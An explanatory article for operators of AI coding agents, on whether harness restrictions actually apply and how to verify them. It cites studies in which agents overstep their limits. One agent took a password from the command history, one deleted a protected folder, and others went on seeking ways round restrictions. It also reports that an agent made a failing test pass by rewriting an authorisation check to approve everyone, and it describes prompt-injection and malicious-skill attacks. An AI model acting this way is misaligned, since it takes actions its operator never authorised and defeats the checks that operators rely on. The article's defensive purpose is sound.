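# Whether settings in AI agent frameworks take effect, and how operators can verify them

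## How an agent framework turns a setting into a limit on action

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the agent framework or harness, that carries out actions for it, such as reading and editing files, running commands, and fetching web pages. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs it. Operators usually want to rule out some actions, and harnesses offer settings for this, such as lines in a configuration file, command-line flags, API parameters, and switches in an interface. A restriction is a setting meant to stop a stated class of actions, or to hold them until someone approves. Examples are "no network access" and "ask before running a command".

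A restriction in a settings file blocks an action only after several steps of ordinary software have applied it. Any of those steps can go wrong, and the agent will often keep working when one does.

This section uses the invented example of Ines, who runs an online shop and uses a coding agent on its software. The software is in a folder called `shop`, which has a subfolder, `secrets`, containing the password to her customer database. She wants the agent to fix her code and stay out of `secrets`. Her agent behaves like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the section compares it with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

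### What happens when Ines asks for something

Ines types "fix the failing tests". The harness adds her words to a longer text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts in the prompt: standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do, the current folder, and then the user's message. A tool is an action the harness can perform for the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a line of text that starts a program). Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name and the arguments it takes.

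The model returns only text, which either is a final answer or contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, a call might name the shell tool and give the command `npm test` and the folder `shop`. Nothing happens on Ines's machine until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a message with no tool call. For this request, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sketches a plausible sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

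Before the harness executes a model's request, it can check the request, refuse it, or ask the user about it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness shows `npm test` in an approval prompt and runs it only if Ines agrees. The example prompt in Anthropic's permissions guide lets the user say yes, say no, switch to another mode, or say yes to this and future `npm test` commands. That last choice saves a rule in a settings file, so answering a prompt can change the configuration. Recent versions start by default in auto mode, where a classifier (a second model) reviews most actions and Ines sees far fewer prompts.

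Once the harness has started `npm test`, the command can open files without going back to the harness. A sandbox can still restrict it, because a sandbox consists of limits on files, network and processes that the operating system or a virtual machine imposes on the commands an agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that Codex starts, such as version-control tools and test runners, inherit those limits. The page distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before going beyond them. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool. Tools from MCP servers (separate programs connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard) have to enforce their own limits.

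The model can also hand part of the job to a subagent, such as finding out where the shop calculates tax. A subagent is another run of a model, with its own prompt and working memory, that returns a summary to the main conversation. According to Anthropic's glossary, subagents have "specific tool access, and independent permissions", so Ines has to find out whether a restriction on the main agent also applies to its subagents.

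### The path of one restriction

Ines wants the agent never to read the secrets folder. In Claude Code's syntax she writes this in the file `.claude/settings.json` inside `shop`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./secrets/**)"]
  }
}
```

Her intention covered any reading by any means, but it has already been translated into a tool name and a path pattern in the file. The output of this stage is that text, stored at a particular place on the disk.

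The harness then has to find the file. Claude Code looks in fixed locations: the organisation's managed settings, two files in the project and one in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's guide to settings files, Claude Code reads the shared project file from the folder where the session starts. If Ines starts the agent in `shop/src`, it doesn't look for her file in `shop`. It reports no error, which is reasonable because many projects have no settings file. The harness then passes on the contents of the files it found.

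Parsing turns the text into data the program can use. Claude Code requires strict JSON, in which a comma after the last entry makes the whole file invalid. In an interactive session, Ines would then see a dialog offering to fix the file, exit, or continue without the broken settings. If only one entry is malformed, the harness drops it, warns her, and keeps the rest. A scripted run shows no dialog and continues without the broken file or value, unless an organisation's managed settings document is unreadable. Parsing produces rules, each tagged with the file it came from.

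Next the harness combines the sources. For a setting with a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranking source. The ranking, from highest to lowest, is managed settings, command-line settings, the personal project file, the shared project file and the user's own file. Claude Code merges lists instead, so a second file can add to Ines's deny list without erasing her line. A deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other. The effective configuration is the set of values the running program uses after combining all sources, defaults and overrides.

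A harness may have several components that check actions, and the rule must reach each one that matters in a form it can use. Claude Code's own file tools get the rule, and so does the sandbox if Ines has switched it on, because Claude Code merges paths from permission rules into the sandbox configuration. The harness also has to work out which folder the pattern refers to, and small differences in spelling can change the result. If Ines had written `Read(/secrets/**)` in her user settings, the rule would have guarded a folder named `secrets` inside `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps its own files, not the one in her project. A listing of the loaded rules would still have shown a rule about secrets.

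When the model asks to read `shop/secrets/db.txt`, the harness compares the tool and the path with its rules. It tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. This check depends on what the call reveals. This call includes the path, and if the path were a link to another file, Claude Code would check the destination as well. The command `npm test` contains no path, so if the tests load the database password, the rule has nothing to match. Anthropic states that these rules don't apply to scripts that open files themselves, and it points operators to the sandbox for those cases.

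The last stage applies the result of the comparison. The harness doesn't run the call, and the model gets a refusal instead of the file's contents. If the sandbox is on, the operating system can also block access later, when a running program tries to open the file.

Each stage works only on what the previous one passed along, so a fault in one stage is hard to detect from a later one. If Ines's file never loaded, the comparison stage still works correctly, but it compares the request with an empty deny list and finds no match, just as it would if Ines had never written the rule.

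### The file, the configuration and the limit

So there are at least three different things a person might mean by "the agent can't read the secrets folder".

Ines can check the written setting by opening the file, but she has to get the effective configuration from the running program. In Claude Code, the `/status` command lists the settings files that loaded, though not which file supplied which value, and the `/permissions` dialog lists every rule with its source. Anthropic says in its debugging guide that when a setting seems to do nothing, usually a file didn't load, a file loaded from an unexpected place, or another file overrode it. In each case, the effective configuration differs from the written setting.

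The actual limit is what the agent can and can't do on this machine in this session, and it can differ from the effective configuration in either direction. The rule may be loaded and correct while the test suite reads the password anyway. Or the rule may be missing and the read may fail all the same, because the operating-system account that runs the agent has no right to open that folder. In the second case the agent really can't read the secrets, but Ines's setting has nothing to do with it, and the protection will vanish on the day she runs the agent under another account. (This is why a blocked test read needs a positive control, the same read with the restriction off, which must succeed.)

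An agent's own account of its limits is weak evidence that they are enforced, because the model's information about them comes largely from the prompt. Codex, for example, inserts a written description of the sandbox and the approval rules there. An answer such as "I don't have access to that folder" may only repeat that description, without showing whether anything blocks access. An instruction that Ines writes into the prompt is likewise advisory, since it works only if the model follows it, whereas an enforced setting doesn't depend on the model's choice.

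A restriction is in force when something stops or holds every action of the stated class, by every route in its scope. Ines wants to restrict reading anything under `shop/secrets`. The routes include the file-reading tool, shell commands, programs those commands start, subagents, and any connected MCP server with disk access. The restriction's coverage is the share of those routes that pass through the check. A rule that stops only the file-reading tool is working as designed, but the restriction Ines intended isn't in force.

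Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this standard in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pages of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of course slides on computer security. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. They say designers find this hard to meet because the requirement is negative. One successful read is enough for Ines to show that the agent can read `secrets`, but showing that it can't requires accounting for every route.

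### Why a lost restriction goes unnoticed

A silent failure occurs when a setting has no effect, or less effect than stated, and the operator receives no error. Whether a fault is silent can depend on the situation. Ines's stray comma produces a dialog when she runs the agent interactively, but in a scripted overnight run no dialog appears and the agent works all night without the deny rule.

If her file also contained an allow rule letting `npm test` run without approval, and the harness never loaded the file, she would find out about the missing allow rule almost at once. In Manual mode, the agent would stop at its first test run and ask for approval she thought she had already given. The missing deny rule would not trigger a prompt when the agent read files in `shop/secrets`, because Claude Code by default lets the agent read files in the project folder without approval.

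Saltzer and Schroeder, in the pages that Levchenko reproduces, base a design principle on this asymmetry. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse too much, which users quickly detect, whereas a mistake in one that excludes access tends to let things through, a failure that "may go unnoticed in normal use". They therefore advise designers to start from no access and grant what the work requires. Ines's deny rule does the opposite by blocking a folder in a project that is otherwise open.

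If the agent unexpectedly asks for approval to run a command that the allow rule covers, that suggests the whole file failed to load, including the deny rule. This is a poor check on the deny rule, because it catches a file that the harness didn't find or couldn't parse but misses a deny rule that loaded properly and points at the wrong folder. In auto mode the request may not appear even if the file failed to load, because the classifier will probably let `npm test` through without asking anyone.

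Ines also can't learn much from a long period in which the agent never goes into `secrets`. Suppose that one task in 200 takes the agent there for some innocent reason, such as a search for a configuration value, and that tasks are independent. The chance that it never goes there in 100 tasks is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. When that happens, a working rule and a missing rule leave the same record, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

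In the other 39 per cent, the records differ, but a working rule is easier to notice than a missing one. A working rule leaves a refusal, which Ines may notice because the agent mentions it or because it holds up the task. When the rule is missing, the record shows one successful file read among dozens, and the task finishes slightly sooner than it would have with the rule. If a subagent read the file, the main conversation contains only the subagent's summary.

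## What makes a setting advisory or enforced

Suppose Ines wants a second restriction, that the agent must not change customer records. She could write that in the agent's standing instructions, or she could make sure the agent has no password for the customer database. The two differ only when the model tries to change a record, because the missing password blocks the change and the instruction does not.

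A setting is advisory if its effect depends on the model complying, or on another component that can ignore it. It is enforced if a mechanism that the model can't switch off applies it. An operator can classify a setting by assuming that the model has already asked for the forbidden action, through a mistake, a misreading or a hostile text, and working out what happens next. The harness carries out the request if Ines relied on the sentence, but the database server refuses the login if she withheld the password.

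Under this definition, where a setting is stored also matters. If the agent can edit the file that holds a rule, the model can switch the rule off, so the setting is advisory even if the harness checks it reliably. An enforced setting is not always in force, as with Ines's deny rule on `secrets`.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, use a finer scale for the constraints that agent programs place on their calls to a model. A constraint is prompt-only if the program states it to the model but never checks that it was followed. It is code-checked if the program tests for violations and rejects or repairs them. It is capability-bound if the program has no means of violating it, for example because the model never gets the tool. The levels are ranked by what can break the constraint. A model error or an injected instruction can break a prompt-only constraint,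 but only a bug in the check can break a code-checked one. By definition, nothing can break a capability-bound constraint, so the hard part for an operator is establishing that the capability is absent.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set the classic standard for an enforcement mechanism. He was reporting for a US Air Force study of how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The central idea is the reference monitor, a component that receives every request to use a file or other resource and permits or refuses it according to stored permissions. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

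- It always runs, so no request reaches a resource without passing through it.
- Nobody whom it restricts can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirement that it always runs is what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The size requirement corresponds to their principle of economy of mechanism, which is to keep a design as simple and small as possible.

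Anderson's remarks on testing explain why size matters. The Air Force had used "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system. Other flaws may remain after the ones a team finds are repaired, and if a team finds none, Anderson concludes only that the security state of the system "is unknown". Confidence therefore has to come from examining the mechanism itself, which people can do only if it is small enough.

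Anderson was worried about malicious users. He observed that commercial systems of his day had controls to contain accidents and errors, because their designers had assumed a benign environment. Much of what a coding agent does wrong is closer to an accident, so a mechanism that falls short of his standard can still be useful. But an agent also reads web pages, files and tool output that strangers wrote, and instructions hidden in that text (prompt injection) can make the model act like a malicious user. A restriction that must withstand prompt injection has to come close to Anderson's standard.

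### Five ways to protect the customer records

Ines has five options, which the table orders by who has to cooperate for the restriction to hold.

| Setting | Who must cooperate | Does it always run? | Is it tamper-proof? | Is it small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in `AGENTS.md` | The model, every time | There is no check to run | No, other text in the prompt can contradict it | No |
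| A tool's read-only hint | The tool's author and the harness | Only where the harness consults it | No, the tool's server supplies it | The hint is; the tool behind it may not be |
| A harness rule on tool calls | The harness | On tool calls, though not inside the programs they start | Only if the agent can't edit the rules | Seldom |
| An operating-system sandbox | The operating system, and the harness that starts it | For every process inside it | Largely, if its configuration lies outside the agent's reach | Not by Anderson's standard |
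| A credential the agent never had | The database server | On every login | Yes, unless the agent can find or obtain a credential | The permission is; the server isn't |

`AGENTS.md` is a file of standing instructions that several harnesses add to the prompt. Claude Code's equivalent is `CLAUDE.md`. If Ines writes "never change customer records" there, the harness copies the sentence into the prompt, but nothing checks later tool calls against it. Anthropic says that such text shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

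The read-only hint comes from the Model Context Protocol. Suppose Ines connects a server for her customer database, and one of its tools carries the label `readOnlyHint: true`, which is the server's own description of the tool. A blog post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four such labels, covering whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A tool without labels is assumed to write data, make destructive changes, be unsafe to repeat and deal with the outside world. The specification requires clients, meaning harnesses, to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many servers ship without labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults for unlabeled tools.

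During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it knows it can't trust. Part of the answer is that a harness can safely let an untrusted hint add checks, but not remove them. If a harness asks for confirmation because a tool is wrongly marked destructive, Ines only has to make an unnecessary click. If it skips confirmation because a tool is wrongly marked read-only, she can lose the records, even if the server's author was careless rather than dishonest. The Model Context Protocol post says of such hints, "They aren't enforcement," and leaves guarantees to network controls and sandboxes.

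The post predates the 28 July 2026 revision of the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request in that revision carries its protocol version, so an operator can find out which edition's definitions apply. Model Context Protocol's interest group on these labels still lists as an open question how the labels should interact with "trust, security, and human-in-the-loop requirements".

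A harness rule does not depend on the model's agreement. Anthropic's Claude Code has two kinds of deny rule. A rule that gives only a tool's name removes the tool from the model's view, which makes the tool capability-bound in Weng's terms. A rule with a pattern leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls, so it is code-checked. Ines could use the first kind to remove the database server's update tool. That rule would not block a shell command that reaches the same database, and rules that match command text can miss some commands.

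An agent could tamper with the project's rules, because they sit in a folder where it works. Claude Code treats `.claude`, which holds the settings file, as a protected path and normally asks before writing to it, but its most permissive mode skips that prompt. A rule is safer in an organisation's managed settings, which other settings can't override.

Some harness rules enforce a pause but leave the decision to a person or another model. An "ask" rule reliably holds the call, but its effect then depends on how carefully Ines reads the prompt. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Those requests may all have deserved approval, but someone who nearly always approves can easily approve a request they should have refused. In auto mode, a second model decides. The agent can't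 skip that review, but the second model's judgement may not match what Ines meant.

With a sandbox, the harness doesn't have to make each decision. If Ines's sandbox blocks connections to the database, a script that her tests start can't connect either, however the command was worded. The harness still has to start the sandbox, and that can fail. Her database server, like other Model Context Protocol servers used with Codex, would also run outside the sandbox and keep its own connection. No mainstream sandbox meets Anderson's third requirement, because the kernel that enforces it has millions of lines of code. But the operator does get a mechanism that many people have examined and that doesn't change when she switches models.

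Ines's fifth option is to give the agent no database login, or one that can only read. The database server then refuses every change, without relying on the model or the harness. This is the strongest of the five options, but only if the agent can't get hold of another login. In a test reported in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Claude Code to deploy a service. Nobody had given the agent the database password, but it found the password in the machine's command history, copied it into a deployment file and finished the job.

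An agent can also inherit a credential from the person who runs it. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article relaying a report in The New Stack, describes such a case at Amazon. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly had an engineer's broad access, which let it delete and rebuild an environment without the usual two-person approval. The account is second-hand, but the fault is easy to reproduce because a program ordinarily runs with the rights of whoever started it.

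### How far written instructions hold

Qu and colleagues measured how often coding agents take actions outside the scope of a harmless task. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, covering four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and six models. Each scenario contains traps, such as a backup file that holds the only copy of some production passwords, in a folder the user wants tidied. A run counts as overeager if the agent changes something it had no authority to change or reads a listed sensitive location. The benchmark applies fixed rules to the logs and files to decide this, rather than using a model as judge.

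The best-known result comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios, each in two versions. The versions are identical except that one includes a block of text headed "Scope of consent" that states what the agent may do.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For the first row, the experimenters removed a block and used GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model, though news accounts, including Playtech's, describe the result as the effect of one sentence on Claude Code. The row for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 shows a smaller drop, and the rate never reaches zero. GLM-4.6's true rate may not be zero either, because with 76 runs the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 4.8 per cent.

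On these scenarios, a clear written scope cut overreach by a factor of four or more. Qu and colleagues interpret the contrast as agents matching the text of a declaration when they should be inferring boundaries from the task. The results don't establish that, since an agent that understood the declaration and obeyed it would produce them too.

That benefit nearly disappears in the 500-scenario set, where the experimenters varied the wording, files and traps as well as how explicitly they stated the scope. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the overeager rate was 14.4 per cent with no statement of scope, 12.2 per cent with a hint in a README file, and 11.8 per cent with an explicit statement of what was out of scope. The 2.6-point difference between the first and last rates isn't statistically significant. The paper treats the 76-scenario result as an upper bound for especially sensitive cases,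 which seems right. For an operator, the 11.8 per cent rate that remains despite an explicit statement matters more than the difference. In one run with such a statement, OpenHands deleted a folder containing a README marked "do not delete".

The benchmark's rules are somewhat too strict. People re-examined a sample of 50 runs, of which the rules had flagged 25, and upheld 19. The benchmark also sets traps deliberately, so its rates don't represent ordinary use. The same is true of *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark that generates scenarios to provoke the behaviour and found it in 19.51 per cent of benign tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management cases while still appearing to complete their tasks.

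In Qu's study, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7 per cent of runs in the Claude Code harness and 1.1 per cent in the OpenHands harness. The paper attributes the low rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. But the experimenters had switched off interactive confirmation in the harnesses, including OpenHands, so an enforced approval step can't explain the gap. The gap probably comes from how OpenHands instructs or runs the model, which would make the low rate another advisory effect.

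Ji and colleagues studied the related problem of what an agent does when an instruction leaves something out. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, making 2,208 requests in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran every version on five combinations of harness and model, with confirmation switched off.

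The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed at least one boundary as 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, but the body shows that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Including runs in which it stopped or asked, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. Most of the variation came from how clearly the request identified the target. When the request gave the exact object, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and did nothing extra. When several objects fitted the description equally badly, that fell to 8.6 per cent. The agent went ahead almost as often when the request signalled wide or irreversible damage (64.0 per cent) as when it signalled contained damage (65.5 per cent).

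These agents hadn't received a restriction like Ines's, so they weren't disobeying one. The study is still relevant because every written restriction leaves some cases unclear. "Never change customer records" doesn't specify whether it covers a test copy of the database or a script that renames a column. The results suggest that an agent will often guess in such cases, and that a general warning ("careful, this is production") is a poor substitute for identifying the database.

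### What developers leave to the prompt

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model, and found 5,017 constraints on those calls. The programs check 70.5 per cent of the constraints in code, and another 7.6 per cent are capability-bound. The programs only state the remaining 22 per cent or so to the model. Among constraints on the request itself, the share only stated to the model is 67 per cent. Code could have checked 268 of the constraints that are only stated, such as a limit on the length of a list.

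The 78 per cent figure covers the developers' own constraints, many of which concern formatting, retries and the like, so it does not show that 78 per cent of operators' restrictions are enforced. A comparison with what each call needed is more relevant. One set of software agents derived the needed constraints from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers corrected the result. Although 82 per cent of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3 per cent met every need identified this way. A quarter of the constraints that needed a capability boundary had one.

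The 5.3 per cent depends on what the reviewers considered necessary, and most of the gaps were harmless, since only 7 per cent lay on a path to a security failure. Some of the faults still show how a check can fail. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, a policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision. Gemini CLI has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy, but the check treats an empty or unreadable answer as approval. An inventory of the code would count both as checks, but neither satisfies the reference monitor's first requirement, that no action reaches its target without a real decision.

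### What advisory settings are good for

The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes an operating system's enforcement mechanism as authorising requests from subjects, such as processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files. The request doesn't include the operation's purpose. In another of Qu's runs, the user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass, and it did so by rewriting the program's authorisation check to approve everyone. A legitimate fix might have edited the same file with the same tool, in which case no rule about files could have allowed the fix and blocked this change. The instruction "don't weaken authentication to make a test pass" at least addresses the difference. Weng and colleagues met the same limit when they patched 38 faults they had triggered. Every patch stopped the original attack, but 15 left some risk, in some cases because removing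 it required judging meaning, which pattern matching can't do.

Advisory settings also reduce the number of attempts that an enforced setting has to catch. At the rates the paired test found for Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 similar tasks would produce about 158 overreaches without the written scope and about 39 with it. If a separate check stops 90 per cent of them, about 16 get through without the written scope and 4 with it, assuming the instruction doesn't change which routes the agent tries. Ines would also get fewer interruptions. An explanation can also help after a refusal. When she denies a request in Claude Code and adds a comment, the harness passes it to the model as the reason. A comment may be worth adding, since Playtech relays an Anthropic report of cases in which Claude met a restriction and kept looking for another way to finish.

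So Ines should write the sentence in `AGENTS.md` even if she also withholds the password. But she shouldn't rely on the sentence alone when a single breach would be serious. At 3.9 per cent, an agent doing 20 such tasks a day would overreach about four times in a five-day week. Her real tasks are probably less tempting than the benchmark's, but she doesn't know by how much, and the figure may change whenever she updates the model. It is also an average over harmless requests, so it doesn't apply when the prompt contains a hostile argument against her instruction. This hardly matters if the agent keeps renaming variables she didn't ask about, because she can see the change and undo it. For customer records, she needs a mechanism that blocks the action even when the model attempts it.

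## Settings that are accepted but do nothing

Suppose Ines has chosen a mechanism that the model can't switch off and has written the setting for it. The setting may still have no effect, even though it appears in a file or on a settings screen and no other source has overridden it, because the harness dropped it somewhere between the file and the check. This can happen at nearly every stage of a restriction's path, and the operator gets a message at only some of them.

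### Files and entries that the harness skips

The simplest case is a file that the harness never opens. Git reads the paths it should ignore from a file called `.gitignore`, and other tools have copied the convention, so Ines might reasonably create a `.claudeignore` file containing the line `secrets/`. Anthropic states that such a file has no effect in Claude Code and tells users to move its entries into `Read` deny rules. Claude Code never parses the file, so even a garbled `.claudeignore` would produce no syntax error.

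A bug can also make a setting do nothing, even when the operator has put the file where the documentation says to. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its documentation describes a `permissions.json` file that can belong to a single project. A user of version 3.7.42, built in June 2026, reported on the company's forum that the project's copy had no effect (*Project-level .cursor/permissions.json not loaded; ~/.cursor/permissions.json works*). Cursor replied that this was "a real bug, not a misconfiguration" and confirmed that the program applied only the copy in the user's home directory.

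That file held allowlists of commands that can run without approval, so the fault made Cursor more restrictive than the user wanted. *Cli*, another forum report, describes a fault with the same effect. Cursor's command-line agent saved an approval to a file that the project's file overrode, so the same dialog kept coming back. Extra approval prompts make faults like these noticeable, and would have done the same for Ines's missing allow rule.

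A harness may also read the file but ignore a key in it. An organisation can block particular models in Claude Code with `deniedModels`, but only in managed settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the key in user and project files and displays a warning. Claude Code also ignores `modelPicker`, which controls the names in the model menu, when it appears in a project file. This protects users by preventing a downloaded project from relabelling the menu.

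Single rules can disappear in the same way. Suppose Ines's database server has an update tool that takes a table name, and she wants to deny updates only to the `customers` table. A Claude Code rule can specify a tool's argument in parentheses after the tool's name. But when Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips every rule that has parentheses and begins with `mcp__`, the prefix for tools from MCP servers. Ines would have to pass this rule with the `--disallowedTools` flag at startup. Claude Code lists the skipped rule in the invalid-settings dialog at the start of an interactive session and in the output of `claude doctor`, a diagnostic command. Her overnight scripts show no dialog, so she should run `claude doctor` before she relies on them.

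An upgrade can stop a setting from working. Version 0.32.0 of Kimi Code CLI, Moonshot AI's coding agent, replaced `max_steps_per_run`, which limited how long the agent could keep working, with `max_steps_per_turn`. Moonshot AI's *Configuration files* explains that the program now ignores the old key and prints a warning at startup. There is no limit unless the new key is set, so an operator who upgrades and misses the warning has an agent that can run indefinitely.

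Kimi gives no such warning for some permission rules. Each rule can have a scope, and rules in the user's file with either of two older scopes, `turn-override` and `session-runtime`, are "silently ignored without a warning", according to the same page. Ignoring them makes some sense, since the names suggest rules meant for one turn or one session rather than a permanent file, but doing so without a warning is harder to justify. Kimi refuses to start a session if an operator includes a nonexistent model in the list of models for subagents, yet it ignores a deny rule with an outdated scope without telling the operator.

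### Rules that can't match what the operator meant

A rule can load correctly and still never match a call. In Claude Code, the Grep tool searches file contents and the Glob tool finds files by name. Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as `Grep(secrets/**)` but never applies it, because it checks file access only against `Read` and `Edit` rules. `Read(secrets/**)` would apply to both search tools, though Anthropic calls that coverage "best-effort". Path rules for the Write tool have no effect for the same reason, but `Edit` rules work instead. The problem is easy to miss because Grep and Write are real tools, and `Write(docs/**)` looks like the natural way to forbid writing in a folder.

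A rule can also do nothing because it uses the wrong tool name. Claude Code's transcript labels one tool "Stop Task", but its name in rules is `TaskStop`, so a rule that uses the transcript label matches nothing. Claude Code warns about this at startup for deny and ask rules.

The same rule text can also mean different things in different harnesses. In Claude Code, the deny rule `*` covers every tool, and `mcp__github` covers every tool from a server named `github`. In Kimi's list of disabled tools, `mcp__github` matches nothing, because the working form is `mcp__github__*`, and `disabled = ["*"]` disables no tools. Moonshot AI says that Kimi warns about both. An operator who copied a deny-everything rule from Claude Code to Kimi and missed the warning would run an agent with every tool enabled.

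Versions of the same harness can differ too. Claude Code's rules for fetching web pages can contain wildcards, such as `*.example.com` for all subdomains of a site, but only versions 2.1.172 and later match them. If a team shares a settings file, a wildcard rule can protect one member and do nothing for a colleague who hasn't updated.

A rule that starts with a single slash can apply to the wrong place, as Ines's `Read(/secrets/**)` did in her user settings. The mistake is even easier to make with a full path. On Mac or Linux, `/home/ines/backups` ordinarily means the same folder wherever the user happens to be. In a Claude Code rule, a single leading slash stands for a directory associated with the settings file that contains the rule, and a full path needs two slashes. If Ines writes `Read(/home/ines/backups/**)` in her project's settings, the rule guards a nonexistent `home/ines/backups`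 folder inside `shop`. Because the rule is valid, the harness loads and applies it without reporting an error.

### Kimi's deny rules

The clearest documented case of a restriction that does nothing comes from a security study, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether a malicious skill (an installable package of instructions and code) could make open-source agents do harm. The researchers first found attacks that worked with approvals switched off, then repeated them under the strictest usable settings of each agent that had such settings. For Kimi Code CLI 0.29.2, they wrote deny rules for Bash, Write and Edit, the tools that run shell commands and change files.

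Twelve attacks had succeeded against Kimi without the rules, and six of them succeeded again with the rules in place. The experimenters found the reason in Kimi's source code. Kimi accepted deny rules as valid because its schema, a formal description of the keys and values that a settings file may contain, included them. But Kimi checked each tool call against rules held in a separate component, the permission-rule service. No startup code passed the rules from the settings file to that service, so Kimi was comparing calls with an empty list.

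Kimi's logs contained no approval event before any of the six harmful operations. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the agent never consulted the check. But a check against an empty list would deny nothing and might not leave a log entry either, so their conclusion depends on their reading of the source code.

The other six attacks didn't recur, but an empty list can't have stopped them. The model may have acted differently the second time. Wang and colleagues allow for this by counting a run as blocked only if there is explicit evidence of a block. Someone who tested the deny rules with one of these attacks would have had roughly an even chance of seeing it fail, and could easily have concluded that the rules worked.

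Wang and colleagues write that they used each agent's own records to verify that its restrictive mode was active. This fits poorly with this account, because it's hard to see what record could have shown that for rules that never loaded. However, a later release supports their diagnosis. Moonshot AI (2026) presents the automatic loading of permission rules at the start of a session as a new feature in the notes for version 2.6.0, dated 12 November 2026, and the current documentation describes the same behaviour.

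It is less clear whether deny rules worked in the versions between. Moonshot AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no fix for the fault in the releases from August to mid-October, but many of those releases include unspecified fixes. Anyone who relied on deny rules before version 2.6.0 should assume they did nothing unless a test showed otherwise.

The changelog records other settings that Kimi accepted but ignored, either always or in some circumstances. One option for MCP servers, `executor = "kaos"`, had never been implemented. Version 2.2.0 removed it, so a file that uses it now fails validation, and the operator can at least see that the option does nothing. Until version 0.41.0, Kimi's scripted mode ignored an environment variable that opts out of telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to the company. Over the same period, a switch for an experimental mode worked as an environment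 variable but not in the settings file. An operator who had tested either setting only where it worked would have been wrong to assume that it worked everywhere.

### Cursor's command allowlist

Cursor's command allowlist did nothing in "Auto-Run in Sandbox" mode because of a design decision. Cursor described the mode as running tools in a sandbox where possible and otherwise respecting the allowlist or asking for approval, and it placed the allowlist field directly below that description. A Windows user of version 2.5.17, built in February 2026, reported the problem in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*.

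With the sandbox mode selected and the allowlist empty, the user asked the agent to run a harmless command that prints a word, and it ran without approval. The user then switched on an option called "Legacy Terminal Tool" and repeated the request, and Cursor asked for approval. This second result rules out the possibility that Cursor never asks for approval to run such a trivial command.

Cursor replied that this was a known issue and confirmed that the allowlist isn't applied in sandbox mode. It explained that the sandbox is meant to replace the list by limiting file and network access instead of approving commands one at a time. It agreed that the interface was confusing and recommended the legacy option to anyone who wanted the list to work.

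The explanation describes a reasonable design choice, but the sandbox and the allowlist don't block the same things. According to the user's report, the sandbox let commands change any file in the project. Another user in the thread objected that an agent can make a mess of a local git branch without network access. Anyone who had left `git` commands off the allowlist to prevent that lost the protection, even though the screen still displayed the list. On Windows, the program also logged a warning that its blocking of direct network connections was only best-effort, but the allowlist wasn't enforced there either.

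The thread doesn't mention a fix or show how current versions behave. A Cursor user can check by repeating the two runs, which takes a minute or two.

### Parameters that never reach the model

Some settings apply to the request the harness sends to the model. The request may pass through a cloud provider, or a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, and not all of them support the same parameters.

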